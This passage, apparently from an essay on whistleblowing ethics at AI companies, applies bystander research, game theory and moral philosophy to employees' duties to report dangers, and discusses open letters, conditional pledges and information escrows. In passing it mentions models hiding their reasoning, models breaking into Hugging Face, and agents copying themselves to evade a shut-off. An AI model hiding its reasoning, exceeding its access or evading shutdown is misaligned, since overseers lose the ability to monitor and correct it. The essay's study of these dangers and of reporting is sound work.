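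But a requirement to report can also protect the people who have to report. A teacher who must report suspected abuse can tell an angry parent that she had no choice, and an AI tester with a similar duty could say the same to her manager. Aviation shows how this might work. European Union law requires pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, among others, to report listed kinds of safety incident within 72 hours. It also forbids employers to punish them over what they report unless they acted wilfully or with extreme carelessness, and it requires employers to pass serious reports on to the authorities.

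An AI company or a legislature could copy this for people who test models. The rule would have to list the results that must be reported, name an official outside the company who must receive them, and protect the tester who sends them. Its penalties should fall mainly on a company that blocks a report. Sending the water-plant results would then be a routine part of the tester's work and much less risky for her than it is now. A researcher's general fear about where the industry is heading couldn't be listed this way, so the researcher would still decide whether to voice it.

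## When many employees know the same thing

Aviation's reporting rules specify who must act. Most AI employees have no such rule, and often several of them know of the same danger. The researcher whose model hid its reasoning had about thirty colleagues who had seen the same results. Each of them can tell herself that someone else will speak up. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less bound to act when others could act too.

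### What bystanders do

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked 72 students at New York University to discuss their personal problems over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a room, and all the other voices were recordings. Partway through, one voice began to stammer, said he was having a seizure, begged for help and choked. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and tell someone, and mainly varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

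| Other listeners | Students who reported before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62 percent of those who thought four others were listening ever did. Nobody who had waited more than three minutes reported it. Many of the silent students had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still hesitating when the experiment ended and had never decided to do nothing.

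They suggested three reasons for the delay: each listener carried only part of the responsibility, expected only part of the blame, and could suppose that somebody had already gone for help. All three apply to employees who have read the same file, especially the last, since a colleague who has written confidentially to a regulator won't usually tell the others.

The victim's chance of getting help fell less than the table suggests. If each of five listeners has a 31 percent chance of reporting the seizure before the voice cuts out, the chance that at least one does is 84 percent, almost the same as for one listener alone. But help would come later. About half of the single listeners had reported the seizure within 45 seconds, while nobody in the largest groups had. A delay of a minute or two matters in a seizure, as a few weeks' delay does when a model is close to release.

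This was a small experiment, with 13 students in each of the smallest and largest groups, and they were strangers who could not talk to one another. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) later combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of other people reduced helping by 0.35 of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker when the bystanders were not strangers, when the situation looked dangerous, and when helping carried a physical risk rather than some other kind.

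Colleagues at an AI company know one another, so the bystander effect may be weaker among them. But they usually learn of a danger from a number in a test log, which lacks the clear signs of a physical emergency, and they risk their jobs rather than injury. One of Fischer's earlier experiments suggests how much this matters. According to the British Psychological Society, when a small man became violent towards a woman, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6 percent of those sitting with someone else. When the man was large, 44 percent of those alone and 40 percent of those with someone else helped. Fischer and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to people recognising a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly.

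Employees can also see how calm their colleagues are. In another experiment from 1968, Latané and Darley had students fill in forms while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two people the researchers had told to ignore it. An engineer who sees nine colleagues get on with their work may conclude that the defect is less serious than she thought, and they may conclude the same from watching her.

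*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, offers more encouraging evidence from street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, with about 16 bystanders at each on average. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down in 90.9 percent of the conflicts, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of this by about 1.1. This doesn't contradict the laboratory results, because the study measured whether anyone helped, not how likely each person was to help. On average, fewer than four of the 16 did. The study also counted small acts, such as a calming gesture, and its footage came mostly from nightlife districts. Above all, bystanders in a street can see whether anyone has stepped in.

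Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, tested whistleblowing itself in a laboratory game. One player proposes how to share a pot of money. One or two insiders know the size of the pot and can reveal it at some cost to themselves. Outsiders know only what they have been offered, and can reject it. If the pot is small, a fair offer looks stingy to outsiders, so insiders benefit from telling them the truth before they reject it. If the pot is large, an insider gains nothing by speaking up, so only concern for the outsiders can explain doing so.

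In the game, close to 60 percent of insiders blew the whistle when nobody else could reveal the truth. When a second insider could also speak, the share fell to 20 percent if the pot was large but did not fall if it was small. If two insiders each speak 20 percent of the time, and neither influences the other, the chance that at least one speaks is 36 percent. That is below 60 percent, so the outsiders are worse off with two informed people than with one. The players had no employer or career to lose. But an AI insider usually resembles the player with the large pot, because speaking does her no good, and those players were less likely to speak when someone else could.

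### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem as a game. N people must each decide, without consulting the others, whether to speak. Everyone gains b if at least one person speaks, and each person who speaks loses c, which is less than b. A person alone will speak, because b − c is greater than zero. In a larger group, each person would prefer that someone else speak.

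Suppose that everyone stays silent with the same probability, s. The game has one value of s at which nobody could do better by changing her own behaviour, which game theorists call the symmetric mixed equilibrium. It can be worked out in four steps:

1. A person who speaks gets b − c for certain.
2. A person who stays silent gets b unless the other N − 1 people are all silent too, so on average she gets b × (1 − s^(N−1)).
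3. She is willing to leave the decision to chance only if these are equal, which means that s^(N−1) = c/b, and so s = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).
4. Nobody speaks if all N people are silent, and the probability of that is s^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

| Group size | Chance that a given person speaks, c/b = 0.5 | Chance that nobody speaks, c/b = 0.5 | Chance that nobody speaks, c/b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
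| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 46% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% | 1% |

Adding people makes silence more likely, because each person becomes less likely to speak and this outweighs the larger number of possible speakers. The chance of silence never exceeds c/b, where c is the burden of speaking and b is what each person gains if someone speaks. Someone in a large group will therefore probably speak if c is small relative to b. A confidential channel that people trust lowers c, so it does more good than it might seem to.

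Paying only one volunteer's costs doesn't solve the problem. In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, Bergstrom (2012) showed that the chance of silence still rises with group size if volunteers come forward anonymously and only one of them has to act. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, by Goeree, Holt and Smith, found that people in larger groups volunteered less often in the laboratory, as the model predicts. But total silence became rarer as the groups grew, contrary to the prediction. Some people volunteer more readily than the theory predicts, and a large group is more likely to include one of them.

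The model leaves out things that matter in a company. It assumes that one warning is enough, although an official who doubts the first may need a second. It gives people one chance to decide, whereas employees can wait a week and see what happens. It also assumes that everyone has the same amount to lose. Diekmann (1993) studied groups whose members differ. Suppose that c/b is 0.1 for a senior scientist and 0.6 for a junior engineer. In the mixed equilibrium, each is silent just often enough to keep the other undecided, so the scientist is silent 60 percent of the time and the engineer only 10 percent. Few people would expect the person with more to lose to speak more often, or recommend it.

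The most important omission is communication. In the mixed equilibrium everyone gets b − c on average, which is no better than speaking for certain. If the group agreed that one person would speak, she would get b − c and everyone else would get the full b, so nobody would be worse off. The game has N equilibria of this kind, one for each possible speaker, but as Diekmann noted in 1993, people can't usually reach them without coordinating.

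This analysis describes what self-interested people would do. It doesn't justify anyone's silence, because a group can follow the equilibrium exactly and still leave the public unprotected almost half the time.

### Fair shares of a warning

Suppose that ten engineers at an AI company know from the same bug report that the automatic shut-off for its agents fails whenever an agent has started copies of itself. Their manager closed the report without a fix, and the company has told its customers that the shut-off works. A regulator could force a repair but will act only on a report from a named person. One report would avert 30 bad years on average, and whoever sends it would lose 2. With a multiplier k of 10, an engineer who alone knew of the defect would have to report it, because 10 × 2 is less than 30.

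The philosopher Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argued that preventing harm is a shared project in which nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part, even when others do nothing. He thought it unfair for people who comply with a duty to face heavier demands because others don't.

For the ten engineers, an equal share of the loss is 0.2 bad years each. Equal shares work well for famine relief, since a person who gives her share feeds somebody whatever her neighbours do. But a report cannot be divided among ten people. If the other nine refuse to help, an engineer can achieve something only by accepting ten times her share, which Murphy's principle does not require. When all ten are in this position, nobody has a duty to report a defect that any one of them would have had to report alone. Customers would lose protection because more people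 knew about the danger, which is very hard to accept.

The idea of fair shares is more useful for deciding what the other nine owe the person who speaks. Suppose she loses a year's pay of $300,000 for reporting the defect. Split equally among the ten, the loss is $30,000 each, so the other nine owe her $270,000 in total. They can also share the losses that money can't replace, for instance by confirming her account when the company denies it or by recommending her to other employers. An engineer who is glad that someone else spoke but won't return her calls isn't doing a fair share.

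### Taking up the slack

The opposite view is that those who can must take up the slack when others fail to act. Singer defended it in his essay on famine. He thought it absurd to say that he would be less obliged to pull a drowning child out of a pond if other people nearby had noticed the child and were doing nothing. On this view, an engineer whose nine colleagues will certainly stay silent must report the defect, just as she would if she were the only one who knew.

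The unfairness is real, but her colleagues caused it, not the customers, who need a working shut-off just as much as before. Someone who takes fairness very seriously might let it raise k, but the employee could stay silent only if k were at least 15. Her colleagues' failure also never requires her to lose more than she would have to if she were the only one who knew.

The harder problem is that she doesn't know what the other nine will do. Suppose she thinks each of them has a 20 percent chance of reporting, the rate in the whistleblowing game. The chance that at least one will report is 87 percent. Her own report makes a difference only in the remaining 13 percent of cases, so it averts an average of about 4 bad years, far less than her own loss, which she values at 20. On these figures she is permitted to stay silent, and she would be even if she thought each colleague had only a 5 percent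 chance of reporting.

But the other nine can do the same calculation. If all ten act on it, nobody reports, and each was wrong about the others. The estimate is also less reliable than it looks because it assumes that colleagues decide independently. They have the same manager and read the same news about dismissals, so what frightens one probably frightens the others. If there is a 50 percent chance that everyone is too frightened to speak and a 50 percent chance that each has a 40 percent chance of speaking, each colleague's overall chance of speaking is still 20 percent, but the chance that anyone else reports falls from 87 to 49 percent.

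An engineer who relies on her colleagues to report a defect has to check whether they have. She may wait briefly if a delay is safe, but she needs to set a deadline for asking, since the students in Darley and Latané's experiment who had not reported the emergency within three minutes never did. If she learns that nobody has reported the defect and nobody is going to, she has to report it herself, and deliberately avoiding finding out does not excuse her.

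Checking whether a colleague has spoken up may not be enough to end the waiting, however. If all ten engineers ask on Friday and learn that nobody has, each may again hope that one of the others will on Monday.

### A duty to organise first

The engineers can stop this by deciding together who will speak. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970, in "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?", that people who happen to be in the same place can be responsible for failing to form a group that can decide what to do. If she is right, the ten engineers have a joint duty, and to meet it they must first talk to each other.

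Ten engineers who have never met about the defect have no common plan or spokesman and can't yet decide anything as a group, so it isn't clear who would be failing if the group had a duty. The best answer is that each engineer has her own duty to take reasonable steps towards a joint decision. She can ask a colleague whether he has read the bug report, suggest a meeting, and attend if someone else suggests one. If she does these things and the rest refuse to cooperate, she has not failed in this duty, though she may still have to do more than her share because they won't do theirs.

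Somebody has to call the meeting, and that is also a volunteer's dilemma, but a much easier one. If the burden of inviting colleagues to lunch is only a hundredth of what each of them gains from a solution, the chance in the model that none of the ten does it is 0.6 percent. If the first step is to risk a career, with c/b at 0.5, the chance is 46 percent.

At the meeting they can choose who will report, by lot if necessary, and agree on a date. The others can promise to give that person money and confirm the report. Their agreement needs the same safeguard as California's law on reporting child abuse, under which the duty returns to the others if the chosen person fails to report. Otherwise nine people could end their responsibility by choosing someone who then loses her nerve.

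Organising can be risky, impractical or too slow. One of the ten might tell the manager, and a company may investigate private conversations among its staff, as OpenAI did in September 2026. If calling a meeting would expose an engineer to nearly as much risk as the report itself, she may do better to write to the regulator directly or confide in one colleague she trusts. A group of two hundred, for example, can't meet discreetly, so a joint letter may suit them better. If the company is about to release agents that depend on the faulty shut-off, the first engineer who can reach the regulator should do so, and she can arrange help from her colleagues afterwards.

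### Choosing among the ten

Drawing lots is fair if the engineers are alike, but they rarely are. Suppose the team lead is the most senior, and officials are most likely to believe her. A second engineer found the defect and can explain it best, but the company would suspect her first. A third has large savings but has only read the bug report.

| Engineer | Bad years averted by her or his report | Ten times the engineer's own loss | Must report if nobody else will? |
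|---|---|---|---|
| Team lead | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Engineer who found the defect | 26 | 30 | No |
| Engineer with savings | 20 | 5 | Yes |

If the engineer with savings is willing to report the defect, the team lead may let him do it. Her report would avert 10 more bad years than his, but she is allowed to count her own loss as 20. The engineer who found the defect can then give him what he needs to direct the regulator to the original test, which would make his report nearly as good as the team lead's. If he backs out, the duty falls on the team lead. The least exposed person should usually report first, if the others supply what that person lacks.

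Seniority matters most inside the company. The team lead may be able to reopen the bug report or refuse to approve the next release, which the other nine can't do. Her colleagues are also more likely to doubt their own judgement if she treats the defect as settled.

Being best placed to report singles someone out only if people know who it is. Colleagues can see who leads the team, but not who has savings, a sick parent or a spouse with a good salary. The engineer with the least to lose may not realise it, and has a motive to suppose that somebody else is better off. If the ten can't talk openly about their finances, each can wait longer the more he or she would lose by reporting. Someone who would lose very little would report the defect on the first day, someone with more to lose would wait a few days, and whoever reported it would tell the rest. "Dragon-Slaying and Ballroom Dancing" (1984),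 by Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff, analyses a waiting game of this kind, in which the person with the least to lose acts first.

A waiting rule works badly if people exaggerate how much they have to lose. An engineer who always finds a reason why others should speak up first should ask what a colleague with the same savings and family would have a duty to do.

### The security warnings inside OpenAI

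OpenAI's staff faced a version of this problem in 2026. The *New York Times* reported on 29 September that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack (the report appears in full in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). The reporters saw the emails. The workers told the reporters that the company added no security protocols after the executives insisted on keeping to the schedule.

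Employees also said that other staff had been raising safety concerns about model testing for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said executives dismissed these concerns or acted on them too slowly. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, though he acknowledged "a need to move faster". His statement did not address the emails.

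Each person involved had a different next step. The two who wrote the emails had told executives who could change the tests, and the executives had refused. Their next step was to take their concerns to the board's safety committee and attach the refusal. The report doesn't mention that they did, though they may have. Whether they also had to tell a regulator depends on whether they had reason to expect serious harm.

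The colleagues who had complained separately had the clearest duty to organise. An executive can treat one complaint as one person's opinion about a schedule, and the person who complained learns very little from one refusal. If several employees had compared the answers they received, they would have known that the company was regularly turning down such warnings, which is a much better reason to go to the board or a regulator than a single refusal. They could have found this out by asking one another, without risking their careers. The report doesn't describe how much they knew of each other's complaints, so they may have done this.

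The executives who answered the emails were best placed to prevent the harm. They had no need to blow the whistle, because they could have delayed the tests or added monitoring. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, but its article doesn't name the executives who replied. Once people at that level had refused, the employees could no longer excuse their inaction by saying someone more senior was dealing with it.

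By late September, workers had described the emails to the *New York Times*. Their disclosure came too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack but not too late to prevent later ones, and the newspaper's article reached the lawmakers who wrote to Altman in October. A colleague who had also received such a refusal now had less to add, because the newspaper had seen the messages. But if she could show that the practice had continued since July, she knew something the lawmakers didn't, and she could tell them in confidence.

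Responsibility can also diffuse among the people who receive a warning. In September researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, told OpenAI about a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. Their report sat in the company's official reporting programme until Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, wrote directly to friends at OpenAI and to Stuckey, who responded. Warnings from staff probably work the same way. Everyone who reads a message in a shared inbox can assume that someone else will reply, so an engineer can make one person responsible by writing to a named board member and asking for an answer by Friday.

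According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the matter said that some staff had raised security concerns internally before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Those complaints were about the company's security practices, so they don't show that anyone foresaw what its agents would do. But when a problem is known for years, many employees learn of it. New employees may assume that earlier ones have dealt with it, and long-serving ones may stop mentioning it after a few refusals.

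An employee deciding in October whether to try the internal channels again had evidence on both sides. According to the report, OpenAI had just decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised security concerns, so internal warnings could succeed. Within days the company also dismissed three safety researchers, which gave staff a reason to fear speaking up alone, whatever the true cause of the dismissals. If ten people shared a worry about the next model, they had good reason to raise it internally once more, but together, and to set a date after which one of them would take it to a regulator.

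## Open letters as a way to share the burden

Ten engineers can choose one of their group to report a defect and help her do it. Several hundred employees can't easily do that, but they can all sign the same letter, so that each carries a small part of the risk.

A company can fire one critic more easily than three hundred, so each person who signs an open letter risks less. Managers also find it harder to describe three hundred people as disgruntled. Both effects make it more likely that somebody with power will act. Extra signatures add less credibility if all the signers have read the same file, because they are relying on the same test results.

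Employees can also learn from an open letter what their colleagues think. In early 2026, while the US government was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models, hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They accused officials of trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. An engineer who thinks her colleagues are calm because they are confident may change her mind when she sees their names on a letter.

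### Google staff and Project Maven

The best-known success is a 2018 letter in which thousands of Google employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) recounts that several staff also quit, and that Google let the contract lapse and promised to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance. The signers were asking their own managers for something the managers could grant. It is hard to say how much the letter achieved by itself, because the resignations and bad publicity also put pressure on Google. Google removed the pledge from its AI principles in 2025.

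In April 2026 more than 560 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified military work. About a third of them withheld their names. The employees argued that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", so part of their objection was that classified work would leave them with nothing to disclose.

### The 2024 letter and its four demands

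*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had only 13 signers. Eight had left the companies they were writing about and five still worked at one. Seven gave their names, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who did. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, so the people with the most recent knowledge of the company were the ones whom readers could not identify. They asked AI companies to:

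1. make no agreement that forbids criticism about risk, and not take away vested benefits because of such criticism;
2. set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. support a culture of open criticism, provided that staff protect trade secrets; and
4. not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

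A few weeks before the letter appeared, OpenAI released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. In October 2024 it published its internal policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. Both steps partly meet the first two demands. No leading company is known to have accepted the fourth, which would have burdened them the most.

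The signers may have had more influence on legislators. They had complained that whistleblower laws don't cover risks that involve no illegal conduct, and the federal bill introduced in 2025 would fill that gap. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) trace the bill to the wider controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements, of which the letter was only one part. They note that the bill would also make any contract that waives its protections unenforceable. But it would not protect the public warnings in the letter's fourth demand.

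### The 2026 letter and its endorsements

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026). By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It said that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that they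 did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the petition, and the company announced its support. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment for Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

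Any result of the letter is hard to identify. In September Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training "partly in response", apparently to the letter and to the incidents before it. But Altman had said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause, which is enough of an explanation. A reader of thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought that employees' letters work by putting pressure on management and that this one would fail because it sought to change government policy. Another, who said they sometimes speak to policymakers, replied that public letters give officials cover to act. The second reader may be right, but the benefit would be hard to measure.

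Later letters from AI company staff were of different kinds. In October, the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed wrote to its oversight bodies about their own case. In November, Microsoft employees complained that being required to use AI tools was harming their morale, work and products (Kerr, 2026, *Joyless and demoralizing*).

### What a signature reveals when the company agrees

Outsiders learn most from a signature when signing is risky. Suppose that half of a company's staff are seriously worried about its models. If the chief executive opposes a letter, perhaps 20 percent of the worried staff sign it, and 1 percent of the others. A signature then raises the probability that the signer is worried from 50 to about 95 percent. If the chief executive has signed the letter, perhaps 30 percent of the worried staff sign it, and 20 percent of the others. A signature then raises the probability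 only to 60 percent.

The companies' approval therefore made "Pacing the Frontier" safer to sign but less informative. It didn't remove all fear, since 267 of the 1,134 signers on the first day were anonymous. The approval also makes it hard for Anthropic to call an employee alarmist for saying that AI might outrun human control, since the company supported a public statement that said the same.

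The comments that some signers added show how much their views differed, which the signatures alone do not. akrolsmir's copy includes 70 of these comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophe more likely by contributing to the race.

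Getting many signatures means accepting that range of opinion. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean today's security problems to readers and the end of humanity to signers. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because using the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. He is probably right about that. But a signer whose fears are much stronger than those in the text may leave the public thinking that she shares its moderate view. She can correct this by adding a comment, as Gao did.

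### When signing becomes a duty

When more people sign an open letter, each signer might lose less, but each signature also adds less. Suppose that staff at a large AI company want the board to restore the monitoring of models in training, which managers have cut to save time. Everyone at the company knows about the cut. Restoring the monitoring would avert 30 bad years on average. Each of the first sixty signatures raises the chance that the board agrees by one percentage point. Later signatures add less, and the 500th adds only a hundredth of a point. The multiplier k is 10, as before, and all the figures are invented.

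| Names already on the letter | Bad years averted by one more name | Signer's expected loss | Ten times the loss | Must she sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 2 | 20 | No |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | No |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 500 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.01 | No |

An open letter that an insider can sign at little personal risk can therefore turn her permission to warn into a duty. On these figures, this happens when enough people have signed to protect her, but not so many that her name adds little.

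The last row is less comfortable, because if everyone reasons this way once the list is long, those who could still sign leave the early signers to carry the risk. Liam Murphy's idea of fair shares helps here, although it failed for the ten engineers, because a letter can be divided among many people and their report could not. An employee who wants the letter to succeed does her share by signing. If she is glad of the result but doesn't sign, to avoid a slightly awkward conversation, she treats her colleagues unfairly even though the public loses almost nothing. Fairness no longer requires her name once more names would not help the letter.

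An insider's duty to sign also depends on whether she agrees with the text. Signing is a public assertion, and nobody has a duty to assert what they don't believe. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed "Pacing the Frontier" but called his endorsement conflicted, because he was wary of how governments might use such powerful technology. A colleague with the same doubts would not have violated a duty by declining to sign.

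The risk to signers may depend on the subject of the letter. American labour law protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over their working conditions. The Microsoft employees' complaint about compulsory AI tools fits that description well. A letter about a model's danger to people outside the company fits it much less clearly, so its signers depend more on their numbers for protection. Organisers also risk more than signers, because a company that can't dismiss three hundred people can still look for a reason to dismiss the two who wrote the letter.

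### What signing leaves undone

An employee with only a general worry about the pace of AI development may fulfill most of her duty by signing an open letter, because she has no hidden fact to report and signing makes her opinion public.

If the water-plant tester had signed "Pacing the Frontier", nobody outside her company would have learned that the model produced workable sabotage instructions in 12 of 40 trials. A letter for a thousand signers can contain only what they are all willing to vouch for, and very few of them have seen any particular test log. If the letter did mention the trials, the company would quickly work out who had told the organisers. The 2024 letter was about rules for disclosure, and none of its 13 signers used it to disclose a specific danger either.

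Her signature on an open letter therefore doesn't replace her confidential report to the regulator, which would still avert 13 bad years on average and risk very little. The man who wrote the misleading safety report has even less excuse, because signing open letters wouldn't restore the results of hers that he left out.

An open letter can help the tester indirectly. If two hundred colleagues ask the board to publish every test that the release committee did not see, they draw attention to her results without describing them. Most of them don't need to know what the tests found. A regulator who then receives her report can see that the concern extends beyond one unhappy employee.

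People who sign an open letter may feel they have done enough. In "The Nature of Slacktivism" (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza studied people who first gave a charity some token support, such as accepting a free poppy to honour war veterans. Those who gave it privately were more likely to provide real help later, but those who gave it publicly were no more likely to help than people who had given no token support. The researchers suggested that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good to others. Signing an open letter is also a public gesture, though the studies concerned small acts for charity and so are weak evidence about engineers.

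Some signers went further. Jacob Coxon signed the July letter about six weeks before he resigned. Vie McCoy called it the first letter of its kind that she found "meaningfully reasonable", and by December she too had resigned with a warning. Jasmine Wang, whom Korbak and colleagues credit with coining "pacing" in this sense, also signed before OpenAI dismissed her. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed, so signing doesn't explain her dismissal, but it didn't protect her either.

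### Pressure to sign, and people who decline

A large number of signatures protects the people who sign a letter, but it can expose those who don't. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman was back within days. The letter was perhaps the most effective in the industry's history, but a few dozen missing names are easy to notice, and Business Insider later reported that some staff had felt pressure to sign.

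Declining to sign "Pacing the Frontier" was much less conspicuous. Andrew Trask estimated from LinkedIn's employee counts that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of the launch, according to thezvi. At those rates, readers could infer nothing about a junior engineer from a missing name, though they might infer more about a senior scientist whose peers had nearly all signed.

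Colleagues often can't tell why someone hasn't signed. She may disagree with the text, depend on a work visa, or never have received it. She may even have already sent a confidential report and decided that signing publicly would draw attention to it. So even where signing is a duty, others rarely know enough to blame a particular person for not signing. Organisers can reduce the pressure to sign by allowing anonymous signatures, keeping no list of the people they asked, and never letting managers collect names from their own teams. A chief executive's signature is harder to deal with, because it makes signing safer for people who agree with him but makes refusing more awkward for those who don't.

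### Conditional pledges

The table's first two rows show why many letters never get started. Signing is safe once 50 others have signed, but somebody has to sign first. Suppose only a hundred employees know about the cut in monitoring. All of them want it reversed, but each will sign only if at least 50 others do, so an ordinary sign-up sheet stays blank.

A conditional pledge, which is a promise to sign that takes effect only if enough others promise too, solves this in four steps:

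1. The organisers fix the text, a threshold of 51 signatures, a deadline, and a person to hold the pledges, such as an outside lawyer.
2. Each employee sends her signature to the lawyer in private. The lawyer checks that she works at the company and shows nobody the names or the running total.
3. If the lawyer has at least 51 pledges at the deadline, he publishes all the names at once, so every signer has at least 50 others beside her.
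4. If he has 50 or fewer, he destroys them, and nobody has signed anything.

Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use the same rule when they take backers' money only if a project reaches its target.

An employee who had no duty to be the first to sign an open letter may have a duty to pledge to sign if enough others do. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that her pledge leaks before the deadline, in which case she would suffer 2 bad years, as a lone signer would. That adds 0.02 bad years to her expected loss, and publication beside 50 others adds at most another 0.02. To oblige her, the pledge must avert ten times her total expected loss, which is at most 0.4 bad years. If each of the other 99 is as likely as not to pledge, there is about an 8 percent chance that exactly 50 of them do, so that her pledge decides whether the letter appears. A letter with 51 names averts about 15 bad years,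 so her pledge averts about 1.2 on average, at least three times the amount needed to oblige her.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. If each of an employee's colleagues had only a 30 percent chance of pledging, the letter would almost certainly fail, and her own pledge would achieve next to nothing. The organisers could ask for 25 signatures instead, but employees who need 50 others would then drop out. A better version lets each person set how many others must sign with her. Suppose that 40 people each need 20 others and 20 people each need 70 others. The lawyer holding these 60 pledges removes the 20 whose condition isn't met. Each of the remaining 40 still has 39 others, so he publishes their names.

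Circulating a letter privately before publication can give signers some of the same protection without a formal threshold. Staff passed "Pacing the Frontier" around before its launch, so the first public version already had more than 1,100 names. But Metz and Ghaffary mention that Bloomberg had already reported on the circulation, and a leak like that would worry people signing a letter their company opposed.

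### Information escrows

A conditional pledge suits a text that every signer already knows. "Information Escrows" (2012), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, proposes a related device for private facts, meant to help people who stay silent because the first to speak is the most exposed. A trusted intermediary, called an escrow agent, holds information and passes it on only under conditions agreed in advance. In the paper's main example, a victim of sexual harassment deposits a complaint, and the agent forwards it to the authorities only if somebody else accuses the same person.

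The tester could use one with the payroll clerk, although neither knows what the other has seen:

1. The tester deposits a dated account of her 40 trials. She instructs the agent to send it to the regulator if another employee deposits something about the same model's safety tests.
2. The agent stores the account and compares each new deposit with it.
3. The clerk deposits the misaddressed email that contains the instruction to leave out the results.
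4. The agent recognises the match and sends both deposits to the regulator, who receives the test results and evidence that someone hid them.

With an escrow, neither insider has to go first, and the regulator learns much more than either could have reported alone. An escrow can therefore pass on information that an open letter can't.

Having an agent hold accounts until others come forward works less well for AI dangers than for harassment. Two victims of the same man can both name him, but two engineers may describe one defect so differently that the agent doesn't realise their accounts match. Harassment complaints may also remain useful for years, while the tester has three weeks before the release. She should tell the agent to send her account a week before the release even if nobody else has come forward. California's SB 53 doesn't cover reports to private organisations, so she also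 needs an agent who is bound to secrecy, preferably a lawyer advising her.

A deposit doesn't fulfill the duty to warn, because nobody at risk is any safer until the agent forwards it. An unmatched deposit may even strengthen the duty. If the agent tells the insider after two weeks that no one else has written, she has some evidence that the regulator will hear about the danger only from her.

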